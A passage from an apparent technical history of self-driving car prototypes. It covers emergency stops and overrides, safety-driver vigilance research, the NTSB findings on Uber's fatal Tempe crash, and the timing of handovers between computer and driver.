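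Mazzola also lists a joystick that the driver could grab in an emergency to take control of the steering. This is strange, since the driver already had a steering wheel. One possible reason is that ARGO steered with a stepping motor, which resists being turned while current flows through it. If the joystick worked through the same motor, it would have helped when the vision program made a mistake, but not when the motor or its electronics failed. Neither Mazzola nor Broggi and colleagues say whether the driver could also turn the wheel by hand against the motor. Broggi and colleagues also label emergency buttons in a photograph, but do not explain what the buttons did.

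ARGO's developers had first planned the system as a safety device that would watch the driver, warn of danger and even take control of the car from the driver in a dangerous situation.

VaMP's steering motor sat directly on the axle of the steering wheel, with no belt or gears between them, which made it easier to turn by hand. Gearing multiplies the motor inertia a driver feels by the square of the gear ratio, a factor of 25 in Navlab 1 and 1 in VaMP. Little can be inferred from this about how hard VaMP's motor could push back when it had power. Dyna-Vision's *Sedan car VaMP 1993*, the Munich group's page on the car, describes the safety driver as "always in charge" but does not explain how the driver took over. The takeover on the way to Odense shows that the car had some working method.

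### Remote stops in the DARPA races

No one rode in the vehicles in DARPA's races, so no one could take the wheel. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, published in 2003 for the 2004 race, replaced the safety driver with a radio-controlled stop. An earlier draft had made the teams responsible for a stop system and a following vehicle, but in the final version DARPA supplied the equipment and its staff operated it. The teams could not send their vehicles any signal during the race.

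The radio receiver on each vehicle had two on/off outputs, which let an operator stop the vehicle but not steer it. One was for a normal stop, in which the vehicle's own computers brought it promptly to a halt. All systems stayed on, and the vehicle could continue when DARPA removed the signal. The other was for a disabling stop, in case the normal one failed or the judges disqualified the vehicle. It shut down the engine and as many other systems as necessary. DARPA preferred this output to latch, so that the vehicle could not start again when the signal ended.

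Every vehicle also needed an external stop control that a person could reach from any side and use while the vehicle moved at walking pace. A siren and amber lights had to operate whenever the vehicle was able to move, and had to be on for at least five seconds before it set off. They turned off after an emergency stop, so anyone approaching a stationary vehicle could tell whether it might start moving.

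DARPA used a similar system in 2005. DARPA (2006) told Congress that staff in a control vehicle followed each competitor with a remote stop while a command centre tracked the race, and that either could stop a competitor if danger was developing. The control vehicles were 30 pickup trucks, so the race still needed about as many human drivers as a conventional race. DARPA stopped one competitor, a truck named TerraMax, at sunset, about 80 miles into the 132-mile course, to protect the crew following it. TerraMax stood overnight with its engine running and its computers in automatic mode, then continued at sunrise and finished. DARPA counted this as more than 24 hours of autonomous operation, with no human intervention beyond the stop, the restart and the addition of five gallons of diesel.

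For the 2007 contest, DARPA defined an autonomous vehicle as one with "no human driver and no remote control", but the teams still had to test their vehicles with people in them. McBride and colleagues' pickup therefore had a switch between race mode and development mode. In race mode, with nobody aboard, a disabling stop signal applied the parking brake through a relay circuit independent of all the computers. In development mode, the same signal gave the safety driver full manual control.

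The pickup's computer kept steering while the truck slowed for a normal stop. Navlab 1's emergency stop released the steering because a driver was there to take over, but in an empty truck this would have left nobody steering.

The truck also had a safeguard in case the computer stopped sending commands. The computer normally sent the throttle a command every 10 milliseconds. If no valid command arrived for 83 milliseconds, the computer's share of the throttle signal dropped to zero.

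The truck's steering motor was much stronger than it needed to be. McBride and colleagues put the most torque a driver normally needs at about 10 newton-metres, which their motor could supply at about a fifth of its maximum capacity, so its maximum would be about 50 newton-metres. To match that on a steering wheel with a 20-centimetre radius, a driver would have to pull on the rim with a force equal to the weight of about 25 kilograms. That is possible for a moment, but it is not a good way to avoid a crash. The truck's safety driver therefore had to rely on cutting the motor's power, after which the steering felt normal, whereas Navlab 1's driver could overpower the motor.

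### Overrides in a later test fleet

Deadline Detroit's *When Autonomous Ford Testers in Detroit Grab the Wheel Back* (2019) describes the Ford Fusions that Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company unrelated to the Parma car, was testing on city streets. The software steered, accelerated and braked while an employee sat behind the wheel with hands close to it. The employee could take over by tapping the brake or the accelerator or by gripping the wheel with some pressure, and the company added, "It doesn't take much!"

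A light pull can only have this effect if the car detects it and switches the mode. The driver no longer has to overpower the motor, but has to rely on a sensor and on whatever acts on its signal. Tapping the brake worked as it had in Navlab 1. Pressing the accelerator was a new way to take over, especially useful when the danger came from behind or the car had stopped in a bad place.

The Fusions also had separate controls for ending automatic driving and stopping the car. A yellow button on the centre console ended automatic driving but left the car running. A red one shut down the self-driving system, the engine and the drive, much like DARPA's disabling stop. No Argo test driver had ever used the red button, which is consistent with the needs of city driving, where a car that loses power in the middle of a junction can create a new danger.

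The preference for hardware stops also lasted. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), a contest for student-built robot vehicles, requires emergency stops that do not depend on software. Its judges hold the wireless stop control, as DARPA's staff did.

### Accidental override

If a light touch is enough to end automatic driving, a driver can end it by accident, for example by bumping the wheel with a knee or brushing the brake with a foot. The main danger is that the driver does not notice, so neither the driver nor the machine is steering.

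At motorway speed, a driver has little time to notice that the automatic steering has disengaged. A car as wide as VaMP, centred in a 3.7-metre lane on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, will leave its lane after about 42 metres if the steering motor disengages and the wheel straightens. At 100 km/h this takes about 1.5 seconds. A driver who knows that the system is off can easily steer around a bend like this, but one who thinks the computer is steering has to notice the drift first.

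Requiring a harder pull on the wheel reduces accidental overrides but makes deliberate ones slower and more difficult. A hand resting one kilogram of its weight on the side of the rim applies about 2 newton-metres of torque. A driver making a gentle, deliberate correction may apply about the same, so no single threshold can separate the two. A car could also measure how long the force lasts, but a longer wait delays deliberate overrides.

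Another design choice is whether an override ends when the person lets go. Navlab 1 had both kinds of override. If a driver bumped the steering wheel, the vehicle would have swerved slightly before the motor turned the wheel back. This suits accidental contact but works poorly for escaping a bad command, which returns as soon as the driver relaxes. Touching the brake ended automatic driving until somebody switched it on again. That is better for a deliberate takeover, but a driver who touches the brake by accident has to realise that the computer is no longer steering.

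In Navlab 1, an accidental touch on the brake would probably have been easy to notice, because the van would have started to slow with no foot on the speed pedal. In a car that only steers, such as ARGO, the speed would not have changed, and the first sign might have been a drift towards the lane marking. A sound when the mode changes is a simple remedy and probably better than a high override threshold. A driver who hears the sound can correct an accidental override at once, while one who has to force the wheel loses time in a real emergency.

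DARPA could tolerate accidental stops much more easily because its courses were closed, whereas on a public motorway even a normal stop could cause a rear-end collision. A normal stop sent by mistake delayed a team, but DARPA could cancel it. A mistaken disabling stop could have ended the team's race, which is a good reason for keeping the two signals separate.

### Faults that the person did not notice

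These controls work only when a person decides to use them. Some faults make that decision easy because the driver can feel them, as when the computer jerks the wheel. But if a vision system fails to detect a stationary car ahead, the wheel stays steady and the speed stays constant, as they would on an empty road. The driver then has to be watching the road closely enough to see the car in time to brake.

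The checks in Navlab 1's controller had the same weakness. They could reject a speed or turn beyond the van's limits, but a gentle curve into a ditch was within those limits, so only someone watching the road could prevent it.

Faults were even harder to notice from outside the car. McBride and colleagues describe how an earlier version of their pickup was disqualified from the 2005 race. At a fork in the desert, one part of its software followed the wide road ahead while another called for a sharp left turn onto a narrow, hidden track. The software also registered the truck's own dust cloud and a nearby person as obstacles. It chose the correct turn too late, and the truck strayed slightly off the course. From the control vehicle behind, the delay would have been hard to tell from slowing for a difficult corner. The crew had a working stop control, but the fault became obvious only after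 the truck had made the error.

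## What the safety driver was there to do

A safety driver's main job was to notice when the car needed help, which happened less often the better the car drove. Psychologists had known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Google and Uber ran into this problem when they tested cars that drove much better than the prototypes.

### Supervision, driving and riding

The safety driver was a supervisor who watched the road and the machine while the machine worked the controls, judged whether it was driving adequately, and took over if it was not. An ordinary driver, by contrast, controls the car from second to second, and a passenger has no duty to watch anything.

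The difference between a driver, a passenger and a supervisor is clearest when the person falls asleep. A car with a sleeping driver leaves the road within seconds, while a sleeping passenger has no effect. With a sleeping supervisor, the car drives normally until the machine makes a mistake, so a supervisor can neglect the job for a long time without affecting how the car drives.

In several prototypes one person both drove and supervised. ARGO's driver controlled the speed and supervised the steering. VaMP's safety driver supervised the steering, throttle and brake on the way to Odense, but still chose the speed and started the lane changes. When Cardew held a newspaper open in the Road Research Laboratory's Citroën, he was no longer supervising the steering.

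### The crews

Navlab 1 had room for several people to share the supervision. A driver and a passenger sat in the cab, and two researchers could work behind them at a desk with three video monitors. Dowling and colleagues also describe removable seats for more researchers in the aisle. From the console, a researcher could monitor the van and its control computer, tune the system and recover from errors. The driver was better placed to notice hazards outside, such as a ditch, while the researcher was better placed to notice faults in the van, such as overheating hydraulic fluid.

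Dyna-Vision lists two required people for VaMP, a safety driver at the front left and a computer operator at the rear left, with the front right seat free for a guest. The operator handled the software from a separate workstation, so the safety driver could watch the road.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, at first divided the work similarly. One employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A second, called the event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes this arrangement in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In both VaMP and Uber's cars, the second person's main job was to look after the computer or its records. That person might also have spotted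 a hazard, but each crew had only one full-time supervisor.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such a supervisor might fail. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but most of her reasoning applies to any machine with a human backup.

Lisanne Bainbridge started from the idea that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call somebody more experienced.

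People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

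Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the output swings around the target. These skills, and knowledge of how the plant behaves, fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner.

An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly must act on minimal information.

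These weaknesses matter most in an emergency. If the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the task calls for more skill than usual. Automation that works well gives the operator less practice and less reason to watch. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human to take over, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

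Better automation can make the whole system safer even if it makes the supervisor less attentive. Suppose a car fails ten times in 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 5 per cent of those failures. That gives one uncaught failure every 2,000 miles. If engineers cut the failures to one in 1,000 miles and the supervisor then misses 25 per cent, there is one uncaught failure every 4,000 miles, half the earlier rate. But a company that assumed its supervisors still missed only 5 per cent would expect one every 20,000 miles.

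Safety drivers probably lose less of their basic skill than the operators Bainbridge describes, since many drive their own cars every day. Her point that operators need an up-to-date picture of the situation applies more strongly on a road, where the positions of other vehicles change within seconds and the supervisor doesn't have a quarter of an hour to catch up.

Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

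### Laboratory tests of vigilance

The half-hour figure comes from research on radar. During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. According to *Workload Transition*, they missed more signals the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

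Mackworth wanted to find the best length of shift for radar operators, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. In his Clock Test, participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved in regular steps and had to report the occasional longer jump. The task was easy, but participants missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

The decline also depends on how much a person has to watch. In one later experiment, 48 men monitored a simulated air traffic control display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. A symbol changed at ten random moments in each half hour, and the men had to respond. The men with 16 targets responded more slowly than the others, and the groups with 4 and 8 showed no decline over the two hours. A second experiment gave 16 targets to 26 men and 26 women. Their responses slowed during the session, with no significant difference between the sexes.

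Half an hour is therefore not a fixed limit, and Bainbridge was too sweeping when she called the basic task of monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". But a good automatic car makes dangerous mistakes much less often than once every three minutes, the rate of the signals. The participants also knew that signals would come, and they finished after two hours, whereas a test driver returns to the same job for months. On the other hand, a road gives a driver more to look at than a pointer does. The experiments are good evidence that attention can decline during easy monitoring, but they cannot show how quickly it would decline in a car.

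### Why frequent failures helped

The prototypes failed too often for their supervisors to be idle for long. Missing lane markings, low sun and roadworks all forced people to take over. Between takeovers, VaMP's safety driver also had to start lane changes.

Bainbridge wrote that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience controlling and thinking about the process in their normal work. Similarly, a safety driver who takes over several times an hour practises the takeover, learns which situations the software handles badly, and has a reason to keep watching.

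The people supervising these cars also knew the systems unusually well. Pomerleau had designed Navlab 5's steering program and knew its limits, and VaMP's crew knew how far its cameras could see. A supervisor with that knowledge can expect a failure before the car shows any sign of one. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the circumstances of the trips, not on measurements of where the drivers looked.

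Attention becomes harder to maintain when failures are rare. At 60 miles an hour, a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles needs its supervisor every ten minutes. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, the supervisor waits about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Psychologists call this automation complacency, meaning that a person monitors an automatic system too little and performs worse as a result. They have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes.

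Engineers cannot easily restore the prototypes' advantage by making a good car fail on purpose. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting the system. On a public road, a deliberate failure could also endanger other people.

### Google's trial with its employees

In May 2012, Nevada gave one of Google's cars a driving test in Las Vegas, on a route Google had mapped beforehand. The car passed, but Google's engineers had to take control twice, according to Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off*, which drew on documents obtained by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

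On freeways the software did better, and that autumn Google let employee volunteers from outside the project try it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published before the project took the name Waymo, describes the trial. The volunteers drove a Lexus onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched on the automatic driving. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and knew that a camera was recording them.

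The volunteers said their commutes had become less tiring, and one found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But they also stopped watching the road as closely as they should have. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Supervising the car properly would have taken away much of the relief from driving that the volunteers enjoyed.

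Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports worse lapses by test users, including napping and putting on makeup. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive from 2015, said the company dropped the feature a couple of days after the napping incident. He explained that drivers found it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. Bainbridge had described the same lack of situational awareness in control rooms.

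The company's post dates the trial to the fall of 2012, while Lincoln Daily News dates the filmed tests to 2013. Both could be right if the trial ran into the new year. Astro Teller of Google X, the laboratory that ran the project, also dated it to the fall of 2012 in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*. He said the team had thought its work was finished but learned from the trial that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer."

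The trial is suggestive but limited evidence. Google did not say in these accounts how many employees took part or how much of the time they looked away, so the laptop and the nap could be extreme cases. The company also had a commercial reason to repeat the story once it was promoting cars that needed no driver. But it is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem at the time, because the result meant years of further work on a car the team considered finished.

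The trial also doesn't show whether the volunteers stopped watching because the car drove so well or because they were commuters with little training as supervisors. If training was the problem, professional test drivers should have done better. Google still needed such drivers, since its decision was about what to offer customers, and a company developing a driverless car has to supervise it until it is ready.

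### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own sensors and software, and its operator was alone in it. According to the NTSB, she had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automatic mode and received an award for her work in late 2017. Uber's fleet had covered the same route about 50,000 times.

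She spent much of the trip looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which streamed a television programme throughout. The NTSB studied video of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads and found that she looked down there for 34 per cent of that time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit of 45 miles an hour. The table gives the final seconds.

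| Time before impact | The car's computer | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 seconds | Classed her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Classed her as a vehicle staying in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classed her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
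| 1.5 seconds | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for a second | Looked up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Lost control to the operator | Turned the wheel left |

The car was still doing 39 miles an hour when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

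The computer kept detecting Herzberg but never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and so could not use them to calculate her movement. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber did train its operators for this hazard, having them practise with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. When the computer calculated that a situation needed more than a set amount of braking, it waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave no alert when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

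The computer's braking limits were too low for an emergency detected late. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The NTSB calculated that a driver who saw Herzberg as the car came out of a bend, 243 feet away and 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped if they started braking hard within 1.9 seconds. That limit looks cautious. Police measured braking of 0.92 g for the car on that road, which would stop it from 44 miles an hour in about 70 feet. The car covers that distance in 1.1 seconds at constant speed, so in principle a driver could have waited about 2.8 seconds before braking. The streetlights were on, and nothing blocked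 the view. The operator looked up about a second before impact, slightly too late for a full stop even with an instant reaction.

On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the computer warned her that automatic driving was ending, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alarm, but the fault that killed Herzberg produced none until a fifth of a second before impact. Bainbridge had argued for this reason that alarms should detect rare faults. Uber relied on the operator to detect the emergencies that its software detected late or not at all.

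The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures to prevent complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly because of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

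Mackworth's participants tried to concentrate and could not, whereas the operator chose to watch television. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but one person's conduct cannot prove that. Uber's records are better evidence that the job was part of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company reviewed video and found 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained nine. There were probably more, because it rarely checked the video unless somebody had reported an infraction. Uber is not known to have checked this operator's video.

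### The second operator

Uber had cut its crews from two people to one in September and October 2017, less than five months before the crash. It had replaced the event tagger's laptop with a dashboard tablet simple enough for the person in the driver's seat to use. The company told the NTSB that one-person crews allowed it to run more test cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as an event tagger and switched to working alone in late October.

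The NTSB criticised the cut from two operators to one for two reasons. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The car had also lost a second person to watch the road, whose presence reminded the operator to do the job. The operator probably would not have watched a programme for most of an hour beside a colleague.

How much a second person helps depends on whether the two people's lapses in attention are independent. If each looked away 34 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments, both would be looking away about 12 per cent of the time. In practice, the same quiet stretch of road would bore them both, and each might rely on the other to watch. A tagger who is typing also sees little of the road. The arrangement works best if the second person is also explicitly responsible for watching the road.

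When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had a second operator in the front passenger seat use the tablet and help with monitoring, so the person behind the wheel only had to watch and take over. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, were also using two people. This suggests that engineers considered a second operator worth the cost, but it does not measure the benefit.

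### Shorter shifts and cameras

Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited each person to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 hours. Mackworth's results support shorter spells of watching, but his participants' performance began to decline after half an hour, a quarter of the time Uber now allowed before a break. Shorter shifts would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, with the car in automatic mode for the last 19 minutes.

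Cameras address distraction more directly, if somebody acts on what they record. Google's volunteers knew they were on camera and still turned away from the road. Uber also had a camera facing its operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

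A system like that would almost certainly have caught the 26.5-second look, which came more than 23 minutes before the crash on the same stretch of road. It might have missed many of the shorter ones, since only seven of the operator's 23 downward looks in the last three minutes lasted 3 seconds or more. The last look lasted about 5 seconds, so a chime after 3 seconds would have come about 3 seconds before impact, probably early enough for her to look up and brake.

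A camera can check where a safety driver is looking, but it is much harder to check whether the driver is thinking about the road. The operators Bainbridge described could copy down the numbers from their instruments and still not take them in. A chime that sounds when the driver looks away therefore works well against phone use but less well against daydreaming.

The NTSB concluded that the second operator and live monitoring began to address the oversight failures that had contributed to the crash. It was judging the design of these measures and gave no comparison of attention or missed hazards before and after. Uber also introduced them at the same time as 30 hours of new training and a much easier test route, which would make it hard to tell which change helped.

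### Asking less of the supervisor

Uber's other changes reduced how often a car needed a human to intervene. Bainbridge had distinguished failures that leave several minutes to think from those that develop within seconds, as most road emergencies do. She thought the fast failures required a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

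The Volvo came with a system that could warn of a collision and brake for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automatic driving because its radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it is a favourable estimate, but in independent tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

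After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo system could stay on. Uber's own software no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and could build up braking four times as fast. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. These figures come from Uber, but the improvement is easy to explain, because the old software had detected Herzberg in time and then failed to use what it had recorded.

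Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour and kept its cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at 25 needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45, which helps a supervisor whose attention has lapsed as much as it helps the software.

### Supervisors outside the car

The Arizona governor's 2015 order required a supervisor who could direct the car's movement if necessary, but the supervisor did not have to sit in the driver's seat or even be in the car. A new order on 1 March 2018 required companies that tested empty cars to state in writing that a car could reach a safe condition, such as a complete stop, if its automatic system failed. Uber did not submit a statement because companies with somebody in the car did not have to. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require every company testing automated cars to submit an application that included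 a plan for managing inattentive operators.

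## Passing control between computer and driver

A handover transfers control between the computer and the driver, in either direction. ARGO's drivers handed over and took back control several times on every stage of the 1998 tour. Many of these handovers were routine because the driver could see in advance why they would be needed. Handovers are dangerous when the computer loses track of the road at motorway speed and the driver has a second or two to start steering.

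### Kinds of handover

A planned handover happens at an expected time or place, as when ARGO's team switched the system off for toll stations. An unplanned handover follows something unexpected, such as a missing lane marking. Either the driver or the computer can start a handover, and the computer may or may not warn the driver.

ARGO's program needed the driver's help at motorway exits, as Broggi, Bertozzi and Fascioli explain in *ARGO and the MilleMiglia in Automatico Tour*. It steered by the right-hand lane marking, but an exit has two, a dashed line beside the lane and a solid line that leads off the motorway, and the program could not choose between them. It signalled for the driver to intervene and resumed automatic driving soon after the driver pressed a button. These brief interruptions are one reason ARGO's unbroken stretches of automatic driving were fairly short.

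| Handover to the driver | Who started it | Warning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Driver | None needed | ARGO's team switched off for a toll station |
| Planned | Computer | Request for help | ARGO came to a motorway exit |
| Unplanned | Computer | Signal to the driver | ARGO lost the lane at a tunnel |
| Unplanned | Driver | None | VaMP's safety driver took over in roadworks |

Before giving control to ARGO's computer, the driver had to put the car roughly in the centre of a nearly straight lane, because the program assumed it started there. The driver gave each command by pressing two buttons on the control panel at once, and a spoken message then confirmed it. Even so, Broggi and colleagues mention human errors with the panel among the tour's minor problems.

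ARGO's joystick let a person steer temporarily, while the emergency pedal, the panel or a button by the handbrake ended automatic driving. The car also had a supervised mode, in which the person drove and the computer took control if it detected danger.

### ARGO's hour on 2 June 1998

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 2 June 1998, ARGO drove from near Vicenza towards Ferrara on the third stage of its tour. Its computer recorded the driving mode, lane, steering angle, speed and distance between the right tyre and the right lane marking. The crew had set that distance to 80 centimetres. According to ARGO's *Detailed analysis of an hour of automatic driving*, the car stayed in automatic mode for the hour except for four interruptions.

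The computer ended automatic driving twice when something hid the lane markings, once at a pair of tunnels near Vicenza and once at the end of an overtaking manoeuvre. Both times it warned the driver and switched to manual. The driver switched the system off the other two times, in roadworks with no lane markings.

Tunnels were difficult because ARGO's cheap cameras adjusted slowly to changes in light. Their automatic gain control, which sets how strongly a camera amplifies its image, suited video telephones, where the light hardly changes. As a result, the image turned white at tunnel exits and where patches of new black asphalt met old, pale asphalt.

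ARGO's computer may have detected the missing lane markings in the roadworks as well as its failure at the tunnels. It saved its images to disk whenever it could not reliably find the lane, and the team published saved images from all four interruptions. A driver can see roadworks from hundreds of metres away, so the person could easily have acted before the computer gave up control.

In the same hour, ARGO slowed down for a junction between two motorways that looked difficult, and the computer steered around the connecting road without a handover. The log shows a large movement of the steering wheel there and no change of mode.

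The log gives little indication of how well the four handovers went. Broggi and colleagues warn that the other measurements are useless during the interruptions, so there is no record of how far the car drifted or how quickly the driver took the wheel.

### Faults the computer did not detect

ARGO's worst faults during the tour came when the computer followed the wrong line. Near one exit, another vehicle hid the dashed marking beside ARGO's lane. The only line in view was the solid one leading off the motorway, and ARGO followed it until a person intervened. Elsewhere, ARGO followed diversion lines that workers had left on the pavement after finishing roadworks.

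In a tunnel, the computer finds no lane at all, which is a clear sign that something is wrong. It can warn the driver, but the warning may come too late. At the exit, the image was good and the line was real, so the computer had no reason to give a warning. The driver had to notice the mistake from the car's path alone.

ARGO's method may even have made this fault harder to detect. For each new image, the program chose the line that best matched its previous result, which helps reject a shadow that suddenly appears across the road. But an exit line leaves the lane gradually, so it would still have matched quite well from one image to the next.

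The Munich team reached a similar conclusion from VaMP's 1995 drive to Odense. Dyna-Vision lists six improvements for the next system, including colour cameras, a wider view nearby and a stronger telephoto lens. "Above all", the team wanted the computer to evaluate the quality of its own work and detect errors at every level, from finding edges in the image to deciding what the car should do.

Better cameras make failures rarer, but a person still has to notice each one that remains. A computer that detects its own errors can warn the driver about some of them. This would explain why error detection mattered more than better cameras, though the page does not state the reason.

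One check would not have caught all of ARGO's faults. A check on image quality would catch the white image at a tunnel exit but not the mistake of following an exit line, which was clearly visible. To catch that mistake, the computer has to check whether it is following the right object. Broggi and colleagues planned to track both lane markings instead of one, partly to remove errors at exits. With two lines, the program can measure the lane's width, and a sudden increase is a sign that one of the lines is wrong. The old diversion lines might pass even that test if workers had painted both sides. To reject them, the computer would need some understanding of the situation, for example that the roadworks had ended.

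VaMP accelerated to 180 km/h, too fast to stop within the range of its cameras. This is an example of an error in deciding what to do, and the computer could have checked for it instead of leaving that to the safety driver.

A strict self-check raises false alarms. ARGO processed 25 images a second, so a tunnel exit spoiled about three to five of them. At 90 km/h the car covered only 2.5 to 5 metres in that time. Returning control to the driver for every such gap would be a nuisance, and drivers might learn to ignore the warning. It would be better for the computer to hold the steering steady and wait a limited time for the image to recover.

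### How much time a warning can leave

ARGO's speed allows a rough estimate of how long a driver can safely take to regain control. The car averaged 89.8 km/h on the third stage, or about 25 metres a second. The estimate assumes that the computer loses the lane and the front wheels stay straight just as the road bends left with a radius of 1,000 metres.

A car that goes straight where the road curves drifts sideways in its lane by d = s²/(2R), where s is the distance travelled and R is the curve's radius. If the radius is 1,000 metres and the right tyre starts 80 centimetres from the marking, the tyre reaches the line after √(2 × 1,000 × 0.8) = 40 metres. At 25 metres a second, this takes 1.6 seconds.

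The drift grows with the square of the distance, so it starts slowly. During a white image lasting 0.2 seconds, the car moves sideways by little more than a centimetre, so waiting is harmless. If the computer waits a full second before warning the driver, the car has drifted 31 centimetres and the driver has 0.6 seconds left.

The driver also has to start steering before the tyre reaches the line, since the car is already moving sideways. If the driver's correction accelerates the car back towards the lane at 2 metres per second squared, it must begin within about 1.4 seconds. A tighter bend or a higher speed shortens the time. At 123 km/h, the tour's top speed, the tyre would reach the line in about 1.2 seconds.

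Crossing the line does not always cause a crash. From the right lane, ARGO would have moved onto the hard shoulder, where there was one. From the middle lane, which it also used during that hour, it would have moved towards the slower traffic on its right.

Recent cars still have this problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations their automatic steering could not handle. One car warned the driver when it was on average 0.2 metres from leaving its lane, which left 0.56 seconds. The other warned at 0.36 metres, which left 0.47 seconds. In the ARGO example, a warning at 0.2 metres would leave only about 0.2 seconds, because the car drifts faster as it goes. Warnings this late are useful only to a driver who is already watching the road and about to steer.

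### Taking back control on an automated highway

The American automated highway programme aimed to let ordinary motorists travel with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Before the programme's 1997 demonstration in San Diego, the Federal Highway Administration had tested in a simulator how well motorists could take back control. The agency's *Drivers' Activities and Information Needs in an Automated Highway System* (1996) gives the number of experiments in the series as 14.

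The simulator at the University of Iowa had a Ford saloon inside a dome on a moving platform. The simulated motorway had three lanes in each direction, with automated cars in the left lane and cars driven by people in the other two. No barrier or transition lane separated the automated lane from the others.

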